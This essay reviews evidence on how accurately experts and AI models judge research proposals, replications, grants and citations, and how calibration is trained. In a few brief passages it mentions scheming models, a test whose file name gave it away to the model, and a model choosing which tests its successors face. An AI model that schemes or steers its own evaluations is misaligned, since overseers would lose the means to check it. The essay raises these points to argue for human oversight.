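Testing whether judges are right requires an outcome that does not depend on their opinions. A tester can build a proposed method and measure how well it works, or repeat a published study and see whether the result appears again. Both are expensive, so tests of expert accuracy often use only a few dozen outcomes.

### Which of two ideas works better

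Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested something close to proposal appraisal. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so the same researchers had compared them under the same conditions. A language model summarised each idea without its results, and students with experience of reading AI papers checked the 1,585 test pairs against the originals.

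For the human test, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of these pairs. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five researchers judged the pairs in each. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely in it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Wen and colleagues then took the majority verdict of the five researchers on each pair.

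The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. Individual researchers matched the majority verdict 75.1% of the time, which is only a little more agreement than chance would produce. Each researcher's own vote helps to form the majority, so five people guessing at random would match their own majority about 69% of the time. A figure of 75.1% implies that any two researchers agreed on between 55% and 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but this extra agreement did not make them any more accurate.

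Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic, and these five together got 60.0% right. They present this as a ceiling on human performance. But they chose the five using the same pairs they scored them on, which favours lucky guessers. If all 25 researchers had guessed, with nine pairs per topic, the best of the five on each topic would have averaged about 69%, or a bit less if their guesses tended to agree. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that any of the researchers had skill.

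With only 45 pairs, a score of 22 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 63%. Panels like these could therefore be modestly better than chance, but they are very unlikely to be right three quarters of the time on pairs of this kind. The pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset in their introduction, although their description of the sampling mentions only topics and gives no measure of difficulty. Their own AI system scored 77% on the full test set and 64.4% on these 45, which suggests they were harder than average. Nobody knows how the researchers would have done on the rest. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the researchers got 22, but chance could explain a difference that small.

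The system's score on the full set is more reliable. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, scored 51% before any special training and 77% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners. So the descriptions do contain information about which idea will win, and the researchers had not learned to use it. Wen and colleagues also report that mathematical complexity often misled people into picking the more mathematical idea in pairs where it had lost. A bias like this, when judges share it, increases their agreement while making them less accurate.

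### How predictable experiments are

A low score can mean that the judges are poor or that the outcomes were unpredictable. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how predictable such outcomes are. Three AI models proposed and implemented changes to working programs for eight old machine learning competitions. Five models then saw the task, the existing code and its score, the idea and the proposed code, and predicted the new score. The study produced 269 usable outcomes.

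The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual changes shared about half their variation. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. R² varied by task, from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. The outcomes seem to depend mostly on the idea rather than on who implements it. When two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly the same for 58.

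The study had no human baseline, so it does not show that people could do as well. The 82% is also probably higher than it would be for real research proposals. Bansal and colleagues wanted a balance of good and bad outcomes, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. The proposals were plausible, and many moved the score in the unintended direction, but a predictor could still gain something by guessing the intention. Nearly all real proposals aim for improvement, so guessing the intention would not help to tell them apart.

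A judge with an R² of 0.49 could still save a lot of wasted work when choosing one proposal from a long list, even if it were wrong about most of the details. In a simple model where predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a predictor ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) and 36% for the weakest model (R² = 0.13).

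Experts in the natural sciences seem to be in a similar position to Wen's researchers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. They were right about 20% of the time, while AI models scored between 14% and 26%.

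This 20% is not comparable with Wen's 48.9% because only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. The others required a written prediction or a number within a set range, where guessing rarely works. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13%, so the experts knew something, but not much. They did far worse in chemistry (9%) than in biology (23%) or physics (26%).

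The experts were good at telling which questions they could answer. Each expert rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions rated 1 to about 80% on questions rated 5. Given their overall average, no more than about a fifth of the questions can have been rated 5. The models' own feasibility ratings were not related to their accuracy in this way, but the models also did better on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable.

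If human verifiers can tell which outcomes are foreseeable, a lab could rely on their verdicts in those cases and run the experiment in the rest. Wen and colleagues asked researchers for a choice and a reason, but not for a rating of how foreseeable the outcome was, so it is unclear whether the researchers knew that they were guessing. TASTE provides weak evidence of this ability, since strong confidence after discussion went with higher agreement, but no one has carried out its proposals.

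### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. The proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, and the reviewers had not known whether a researcher or an AI agent had written them. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the proposals, 19 from people and 24 from the agent, to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper, and could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers, also blind to the source, then scored the papers on similar ten-point scales.

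| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their clear initial lead on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin when each idea counts once. On the reviewers' scale, a 6 for effectiveness means noticeable gains over established methods on some datasets, and a 4 lies between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results". So reviewers had expected the AI ideas to work, but most didn't work very well.

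A verifier choosing among proposals needs to know not only the averages but also whether the ideas that reviewers liked best turned out best. In this study, they apparently did not. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, and for excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32. With so few ideas, none of these differs clearly from zero, and a true correlation of 0.3 would fit both overall figures. Noise in the reviews must also have weakened the correlations. If each average was about as reliable as one from three journal reviewers (0.61), even a perfect relation between an idea's quality before and after would produce a correlation of only about 0.6. The observed correlations are much lower than that, particularly for the AI ideas, so noise in the reviews would not fully explain them.

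The reviewers' comments partly explain this. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict", before describing what the paper would be worth if the experiments succeeded. Nearly all reviewers of the finished papers discussed the measured performance. They also noticed missing comparisons, poor metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

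Reviewers could have spotted some of these problems in the written ideas. One AI idea included an experiment on a dataset that does not exist. Others included evaluations by native speakers or experts, which impressed the reviewers but were too slow and expensive to carry out. The researchers replaced such evaluations with automatic scoring in six of the AI ideas and in none of the human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the main results, so over-ambitious plans account for only a small part of the drop. Still, an agent loses nothing by promising an impressive experiment, and a verifier who gives credit for the promise will overrate its proposals.

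The scores given after execution are also opinions, so they are a weaker standard than a benchmark result. Wen and colleagues used the same project's measured results to check whether their system could predict which ideas would beat an existing method. It was right on 21 of 33, which is better than the reviewers' near-zero correlations would suggest but could be due to chance.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

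Experts have done better at predicting whether findings will replicate. To replicate a finding, researchers repeat the study with new data, and they usually count the replication as a success if they find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Forecasts often come from a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out only if the study replicates. Researchers treat the contract's price as the group's estimate of the probability of replication.

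*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports how often prediction markets were on the right side of 50% about whether a study would replicate. They were right for 71% of studies in one psychology project, 75% in another, 61% in experimental economics, and 86% (18 of 21) of social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Simple surveys did as well in two of these projects and worse in the other two. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) reports that markets were right for 73% of 103 studies pooled from four projects. Twardy, who led a later project called Replication Markets, thought that 80% to 90% should be possible, partly because the earlier markets were one-off events that gave traders no feedback.

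That rise has not appeared. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts by Replication Markets with 37 new replications and found a median accuracy of 73% (range 68% to 76%). In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) similarly call market predictions for classic psychology findings "far from perfect" and say that running the replications is much more informative.

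Accuracy of 73% is less impressive than it appears, because always predicting success would also be fairly accurate. In the economics project, 61% of the studies replicated, and the market did no better than always predicting success would have. Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* and succeeded with 151, or 55.1%. On a sample like theirs, a market that was right 73% of the time would beat always predicting success by about 18 percentage points.

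Some of those points may come from reading a single number, the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. According to Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a blog analysis of the 103 pooled studies, trusting only results with a p-value below 0.005 works nearly as well as the markets and takes far less effort.

#### The repliCATS procedure

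The repliCATS project gets its forecasts from small groups who discuss each claim. Its method belongs to the Delphi family, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and then revise their own. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe groups of four to seven people with a facilitator. repliCATS calls its version IDEA, after its four steps:

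1. *Investigate.* Each person reads a summary of the claim, its main statistics and as much of the paper as they want. They privately write down the lowest and highest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, then a best estimate and their reasons. This takes about 15 minutes.
2. *Discuss.* The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons without names. For about another 15 minutes, members compare evidence, question each other and look for reasons that the majority might be wrong.
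3. *Estimate.* Each person privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine these with a formula, in the simplest case an average.

Participants don't have to agree. Fraser and colleagues combine the estimates mathematically to keep discussion from pushing the group into a consensus. Asking for a lowest and a highest value first is meant to make people think of arguments on both sides, although they acknowledge some evidence against this.

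In 2019, Wintle and colleagues had 25 people, mostly early-career psychologists, judge 25 claims in groups of five. The average forecast was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the claims (84%). Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth after discussion, 121 moved further away and 250 did not change. Twenty of the 25 people became more accurate overall, but the gain was modest. The average squared error fell by 0.03, and individuals' initial averages ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 (always answering 50% would give 0.25). The design also cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of looking at a claim a second time. A second look accounted for much of the improvement when Cooper and colleagues' main rater rechecked her own scores.

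The 84% probably overstates accuracy in ordinary use. The replication results were already public, and Fraser and colleagues expected that participants would know some of them, even though the facilitators asked people who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion. In Mody's later test, the groups made their forecasts before the outcomes existed, and repliCATS had a median accuracy of 68%, with a range of 59% to 78%. Both samples are small, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than 16 points. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which announced the results, gives 76% and 78% for the two methods. These figures use the best-performing measure for each method, so they have the same weakness as Wen's best researcher per topic.

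Forecasts of this quality can still help decide what to check. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate, and used the market to choose which to repeat. A lab could rank its agents' findings in the same way before paying to repeat them.

### Why experts do better on some tasks

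| Task | What experts could see | Experts right | A rule that needs no expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two AI ideas (Wen) | Descriptions of methods | 49% | 50%, guessing |
| Natural science experiments (Sehwag) | Set-up and measurements planned | about 20% | 10–13%, guessing |
| Replication in economics (market) | Original paper with results | 61% | 61%, always "yes" |
| Replication in social science (Mody, market) | Original paper with results | 73% | about 50–55%, always "yes" |

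The most obvious difference is that people forecasting a replication have already seen the original experiment's results. A large sample and a tiny p-value are direct evidence about whether the result will replicate. Wen's researchers had to predict how a method would perform from a description, without any measurements. The same contrast appears within Si's study, where reviewers noticed many more weaknesses when they could see results.

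Having a study's results is not enough for experts to judge it accurately, though. Wintle and colleagues mention five studies in preclinical cancer research for which 73% of expert forecasts predicted successful replication, but none replicated. The experts had the original results, but they seem to have badly overestimated how often such work holds up. The papers were probably also hard to judge, because none of the 193 experiments the replication project had planned to repeat was described well enough to repeat without asking the original authors. Five studies are too few to say much about cancer biology, but they show how badly experts can do when they assume the wrong base rate (the share of similar findings that hold up).

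Psychologists had a decade of public failures to learn from. One participant in Wintle's study dismissed a claim partly because "Priming literature is particularly suspect" (priming research studies how subtle cues affect behaviour). More accurate participants more often mentioned effect size and the reputation of a field, journal or author. There was no simple rule for effect size, since some people found a large effect convincing and others found it too good to be true. These patterns come from an exploratory analysis of 25 people, so they are only suggestive.

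Newness probably matters as well. The ideas in Si's study were meant to be novel, and every pair in Wen's contained at least one idea published after June 2024, so the researchers could not just recall how similar methods had performed. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) asked structured groups to predict whether claims from a field that had only just begun would replicate. Beginners and experienced participants both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them. None of these studies varied newness while holding all else fixed, so we can only guess at its separate effect.

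### What alignment research offers

Alignment research has useful base rates for only some of its questions. A lab that scores its agents' work against benchmarks, as Anthropic did, can tell its verifiers how often a proposed training method succeeds. It could also give them practice pairs with known winners, since training on such pairs raised Wen's system from 51% to 77%. Nobody has a comparable record for claims that no safe experiment can settle, such as "this test would catch a scheming model".

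A verifier can see cues in finished empirical work, such as the number of test prompts, the number of repeated runs, and the size of an effect compared with its margin of error. But visible cues may become less informative when agents write the papers. Readers can learn something about a human researcher from a careful write-up, because care takes effort, but an agent can write a polished paper about a bad experiment as easily as about a good one. Agents also have no long-standing reputation in a field, and a new model may fail in different ways from the one whose work the verifier got to know last month.

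Many alignment proposals are new in the same way as Wen's and Si's ideas, so a lab should expect judgements of them to be closer to guessing than to the replication markets' 73% accuracy, unless its own tests show otherwise.

This may not matter much for crisp tasks, because running the experiment is often cheaper than asking people. In Wen's study, the majority vote of five people who each spent nine minutes on a pair of ideas was no more accurate than a coin toss. Their time would cost about $110 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for a researcher. An hour of an agent's time in Wen's study, enough to train a model, cost about $4. Human judgement is worth paying for mainly on questions that such a run wouldn't settle, and the evidence that experts are accurate is weakest for those questions.

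Even good forecasts of replication would only partly answer that question because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a finding can replicate reliably and still be a poor test of its hypothesis. For example, the scheming test whose file name revealed that it was a test could replicate every time. A forecaster who predicted this would score perfectly without learning whether the model was scheming.

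## Choosing research directions

A finding can replicate every time and still not have been worth the computing time. Researchers call the skill of avoiding such waste "research taste". It has three parts: choosing problems worth solving, designing informative experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from the results. For example, a lab with a month of spare computing time might have to choose between studying sycophancy and studying deception. If it chooses sycophancy, it might design an experiment that compares two training sets differing only in how often the user is wrong. If one set turns out three points better, the lab has to judge whether the improvement is real or noise.

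*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides taste more coarsely, into strategic taste, which is "picking what mountain to climb on", and tactical taste, which is choosing how to climb it. People usually discover tactical mistakes sooner. A misread result often comes to light in the next run, and a badly designed experiment within days, but it can take years to tell whether a choice of problem was good.

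### Taste as a saving in computation

TasteVal, a benchmark that Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe published in October 2026, measures tactical taste but not the choice of problem. Each of its eight tasks provides a problem from AI research and a score to improve. A sample task, not among the eight, is to pick the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text for a small model that must handle nine languages.

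The participant, a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent implements it on a single H100 GPU and reports the results without interpreting them. The participant then proposes another experiment, and this repeats until they have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Every participant has the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come mostly from differences in research taste.

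Sherburn expresses taste as compute efficiency. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach that score / model's GPU hours to reach it

The weaker run counts as having needed its full 40 hours. If the expert finishes with 70 points and the model passes 70 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 60 points and the expert passed 60 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Sherburn combines runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another scores 1 overall.

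To set a human baseline, Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert had research experience related to their task and was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on it. They had to design and interpret the experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

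The best of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the processor time to match the best expert. Its final results were only modestly better, improving on a deliberately weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the expert's did. Each run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier's interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and multipliers differ enormously between them. Fable 5.1 (1.72) and GPT-6 Astra (1.60) came next in the standard set-up, but their intervals include 1.

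Anyone selecting human verifiers would want to know how much the experts' performance varied. Sherburn notes "a large variance in human performance" in an appendix but doesn't quantify it. Each expert made only one attempt, so even with exact figures we couldn't tell skill from luck.

The spread also affects how to read the headline result, because the human baseline is the best of about three attempts, whereas each model's figure is an average over six runs. If experts typically differ in efficiency by a factor of two, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the average expert, and Opus 5.5 would be about four times as efficient. The comparison with the average expert may be more relevant for a lab, which does not know in advance which of three people will do best.

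The experts also had to learn how to direct an agent. A monitor rejected proposals that left research decisions to the coding agent, and 75% of its rejections of human proposals were for vagueness. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of processor time than in the first ten, which suggests that people can learn to give agents clear instructions fairly quickly. The rejections probably set the experts back little, because rejected proposals used no processor time.

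Models were still worse than experts at accounting for noise when interpreting results. In the strongest human runs among the transcripts that Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When an agent reports a small gain, a human verifier should probably first check whether it exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

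### Next steps in real research sessions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a comparison that is closer to everyday research. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that sidetracked the session. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64% of the time.

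Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In a footnote, it reports that the models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, the model would do better than the researchers overall only if they could have done better in more than two thirds of their decisions.

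Hindsight probably exaggerates both results. The judge could see that the detour had gone badly and that the strong move had gone well, but nobody had tried the models' suggestions. Still, the results support a modest use of models. A researcher who suspects a dead end can ask a model for an alternative with little effort, though recognising the dead end also takes taste.

### Should people stop choosing?

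These results suggest an argument for taking people out of direction-setting altogether:

1. The best model designs experiments and interprets their results at least as well as the best available experts.
2. Whoever is better at that is also better at choosing problems.
3. A lab should leave each decision to whoever makes it better.
4. So people should stop setting research directions.

TasteVal supports the claim about experiments, at least for problems that fit on one processor and take minutes to score. Extending the claim to choosing problems is harder to justify, because TasteVal's participants could measure their progress after every experiment, while someone who chooses a problem may wait years for any sign of success or never get one.

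Sherburn tested a small step in that direction by withholding the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The experts had also worked on the easier version, and their performance might have dropped as much without a score. Even in the harder version, the models were given the problem and only had to guess how their answer would be scored. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested did worse than researchers at judging safety proposals, a task closer to choosing research directions.

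Sherburn needs a similar step to work out what TasteVal implies for forecasts of AI progress, and explicitly assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the measured ones.

Anthropic gives two reasons to think that people's role in choosing problems may shrink or matter less. First, models have picked up other qualitative skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and they may gain research taste too. Second, most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so an occasional brilliant choice of problem may matter less than it seems.

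The same Anthropic piece describes an alignment project that supports the opposite conclusion. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents can be extremely good at solving the problem they are given even when that problem is an imperfect stand-in for the one that matters.

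Leaving decisions to whoever makes them better also poses a problem in alignment research, because a model that chooses research problems may be choosing which tests its own successors have to pass. The lab would need to know the model's goals as well as how skilled it is.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the doubt about choosing problems applies to people too. Human researchers also get most of their practice from tasks with fairly quick feedback. They choose few major problems in a career, and many of those choices are never clearly shown to be good or bad. People may therefore be unproven at this too, and showing otherwise requires evidence about their actual record.

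### What grant panels can predict

The largest such record comes from grant panels, whose work resembles what human verifiers would do if agents ran whole research programmes. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) linked panel scores for more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers, citations and patents that followed. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held after they controlled for the applicants' publication history, earlier grants and institutions, so the panels were apparently doing more than recognising famous names.

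Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They looked only at the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better. Panels now have to choose among applications in this range, because success rates are often as low as about 10%. Within this group, the scores predicted grant productivity poorly.

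The two findings are compatible because output varies so much between grants that a real average difference can be almost useless for a single choice. Suppose citations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a grant one standard deviation above the median gets 2.7 times as many citations as the median grant. If one of two grants has a score one standard deviation better, Li and Agha's 15% difference means it will get more citations only about 55% of the time. That edge benefits an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it is little help to a lab choosing between two research programmes.

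Neither analysis covers the applications the panels rejected, because nobody knows what those projects would have produced. On this evidence, experts have only a little skill at choosing among good projects. People should probably keep the final say over research directions for now because the models' aims are in doubt and their judgement is untested, not because people have proved good at choosing.

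### What citations reward

Both analyses of NIH grants rely heavily on citations, which are easy to count but can be a poor measure of a paper's value. Researchers may cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, it supplies a widely used benchmark, or they think it is wrong. Some important papers get few citations for years. In alignment research, a finding that a monitoring method fails could save one lab from a serious mistake but attract hardly any citations.

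Mahajan and colleagues used citations to test whether AI models have taste in research, because a paper that helps many other researchers should collect citations quickly. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models (training by trial and reward) by how fast each gained citations over 15 months. Models read summaries of two papers' ideas, without the results, and chose which project a researcher should pursue. The models' rankings matched the citation ranking poorly, even when the prompt said that only citations mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the citation ranking at 0.525 when the model could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

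Mahajan and colleagues call their measure flawed, and they had no human baseline. The low scores could mean that the models lack taste, or that luck largely decides which of two similar papers gets more citations. They also considered only papers with at least 20 citations, which removed the clear failures.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report much higher accuracy. They define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to receive. They trained models to pick the more cited paper in each of about 720,000 pairs, with both papers from the same field and period. Their best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs. These pairs were easier than Mahajan's because one paper had significantly more citations than the other and the model could read both abstracts, which usually mention the main results.

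The model also predicted which of two papers had received better conference reviews (88.5% accuracy) and which had received more attention online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned a general component of scientific taste. But we would expect the same results if it had learned what researchers find attractive, which is related to quality but can also reflect fashion. It must have learned more than which topics and authors are popular, because training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers matched for topic or for author and institution.

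Tong and colleagues then used one of these judges to train another model to propose research ideas. A panel of three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When they repeated the training with an ordinary model that hadn't learned from citations as the judge, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to produce ideas that an AI judge prefers, rather than from the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, which matters because the AI ideas in Si's study lost their lead once researchers tried them.

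A lab that selected verifiers for their ability to predict citations would get people who know what other researchers like. That knowledge would help them spot work that others will build on, but it would help less with finding important problems that the field has neglected or assumptions that everyone shares and nobody has checked.

### A narrow range of ideas

AI agents have also made it much easier to produce ideas than to pursue them. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can take on. Someone has to choose among them, and there is some evidence that the agents' suggestions are too similar.

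Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five ways of organising agents. They started each idea from five published papers and always asked for something novel. They then converted every idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average distance between ideas in the same area was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers.

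Four of the five models were small open ones. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of all (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), so better models may not explore more widely. Combining models helps only a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers.

The true gap may be smaller than these numbers suggest. The agents write up their ideas in a fixed format, while the human papers come from thousands of scientists with different writing styles, so the measure may partly pick up differences in style. A human paper may also cite one of the starting papers only in passing and be about something else. Still, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also finds that model ideas cluster around particular kinds of opportunity, while human papers are more diverse.

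TasteVal's evidence on originality is less one-sided. Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. People also seem to stick to known methods when the task is to raise a score within 40 hours.

Similar projects tend to fail together, so a narrow range of projects is a problem even if each idea is good. Suppose a lab pursues 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they are variations on four ideas, and all variations on one idea succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A verifier who assessed each proposal separately would rate both sets the same.

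Human verifiers therefore need to judge the breadth of the portfolio as well as the quality of each project. Software can help by measuring distances, as Tang and Yang did, and identifying clusters. It can't determine how much breadth is worth having, because a random collection of bad ideas would also be very spread out. A person has to decide which gaps matter, for example whether it matters that every project assumes a scheming model would reveal itself in its written reasoning.

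Telling agents to be more original probably won't be enough, since Tang and Yang's agents were already told to do so. Changing what the agents read seems more promising, because their ideas stay close to their starting papers. A verifier could give each agent a different set of papers instead of a shared literature survey like the one in Anthropic's August study, or ask one agent to start by assuming that the usual theory is wrong.

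## Calibration and how it is trained

Experts often can't tell which of two ideas will work or which research programme will succeed, but they are still useful if they know when they are guessing and their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

A verifier is calibrated if the probabilities they assign to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims they rate 80% likely are true. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

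A judge can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn will be a boy at 50%. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is calibrated, but parents learn nothing from the forecast. Similarly, a verifier who knows that 60% of the agents' claims hold up could be calibrated by answering "60%" every time, without reading any papers.

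### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. If f is the stated probability that a claim is true, and o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a verifier's stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting true claims as 1 and false claims as 0. Lower scores are better, and a verifier who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Verifiers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a verifier who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain it is true.

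The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = average of (f − s)²
- resolution = average of (s − b)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Here b is the share of all claims that are true, and s is the share that are true among claims the judge gave the same probability. Uncertainty depends only on the claims, so judges can't change it.

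Suppose two verifiers, Ana and Ben, rate the same ten research claims, six of which are true. Ana gives every claim a 60% chance of being true. Ben gives a 90% chance to five claims, four of which are true, and a 10% chance to the other five, two of which are true. Ben's calibration error is the average of (0.9 − 0.8)² and (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.05. The shares of true claims in his two groups, 0.8 and 0.4, each differ from the overall share of 0.6 by 0.2, so his resolution is 0.2², or 0.04.

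| | Ana | Ben | Ben, if he said 80% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ana has the slightly better score, but only Ben's answers help the lab decide which claims to trust. He could overtake her just by giving less extreme numbers, whereas Ana would have to learn to judge the claims. A lab that picked verifiers by total score could therefore pick the wrong person, particularly if calibration is easier to teach than discrimination.

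Ten claims are also far too few to measure calibration. If Ben said 80% for some claims and 40% for the rest, and was perfectly calibrated in the long run, his calibration error on ten claims would still average 0.04 by chance. On 200 claims, it would average 0.002.

### Feedback on one's own confidence

In a classic training experiment, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments each. Participants answered two-choice general knowledge questions and stated how likely they were to be right. After each session, they saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with the experimenters for five to ten minutes.

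Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Roughly a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes a further test of 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, that most of the trained participants took 3 to 12 months later. Untrained people said they were certain of 22.4% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. Trained people said they were certain of 9.6%, and 96% of those were right. An untrained person was therefore certain but wrong on about 17 of the 500 questions, and a trained person on about two.

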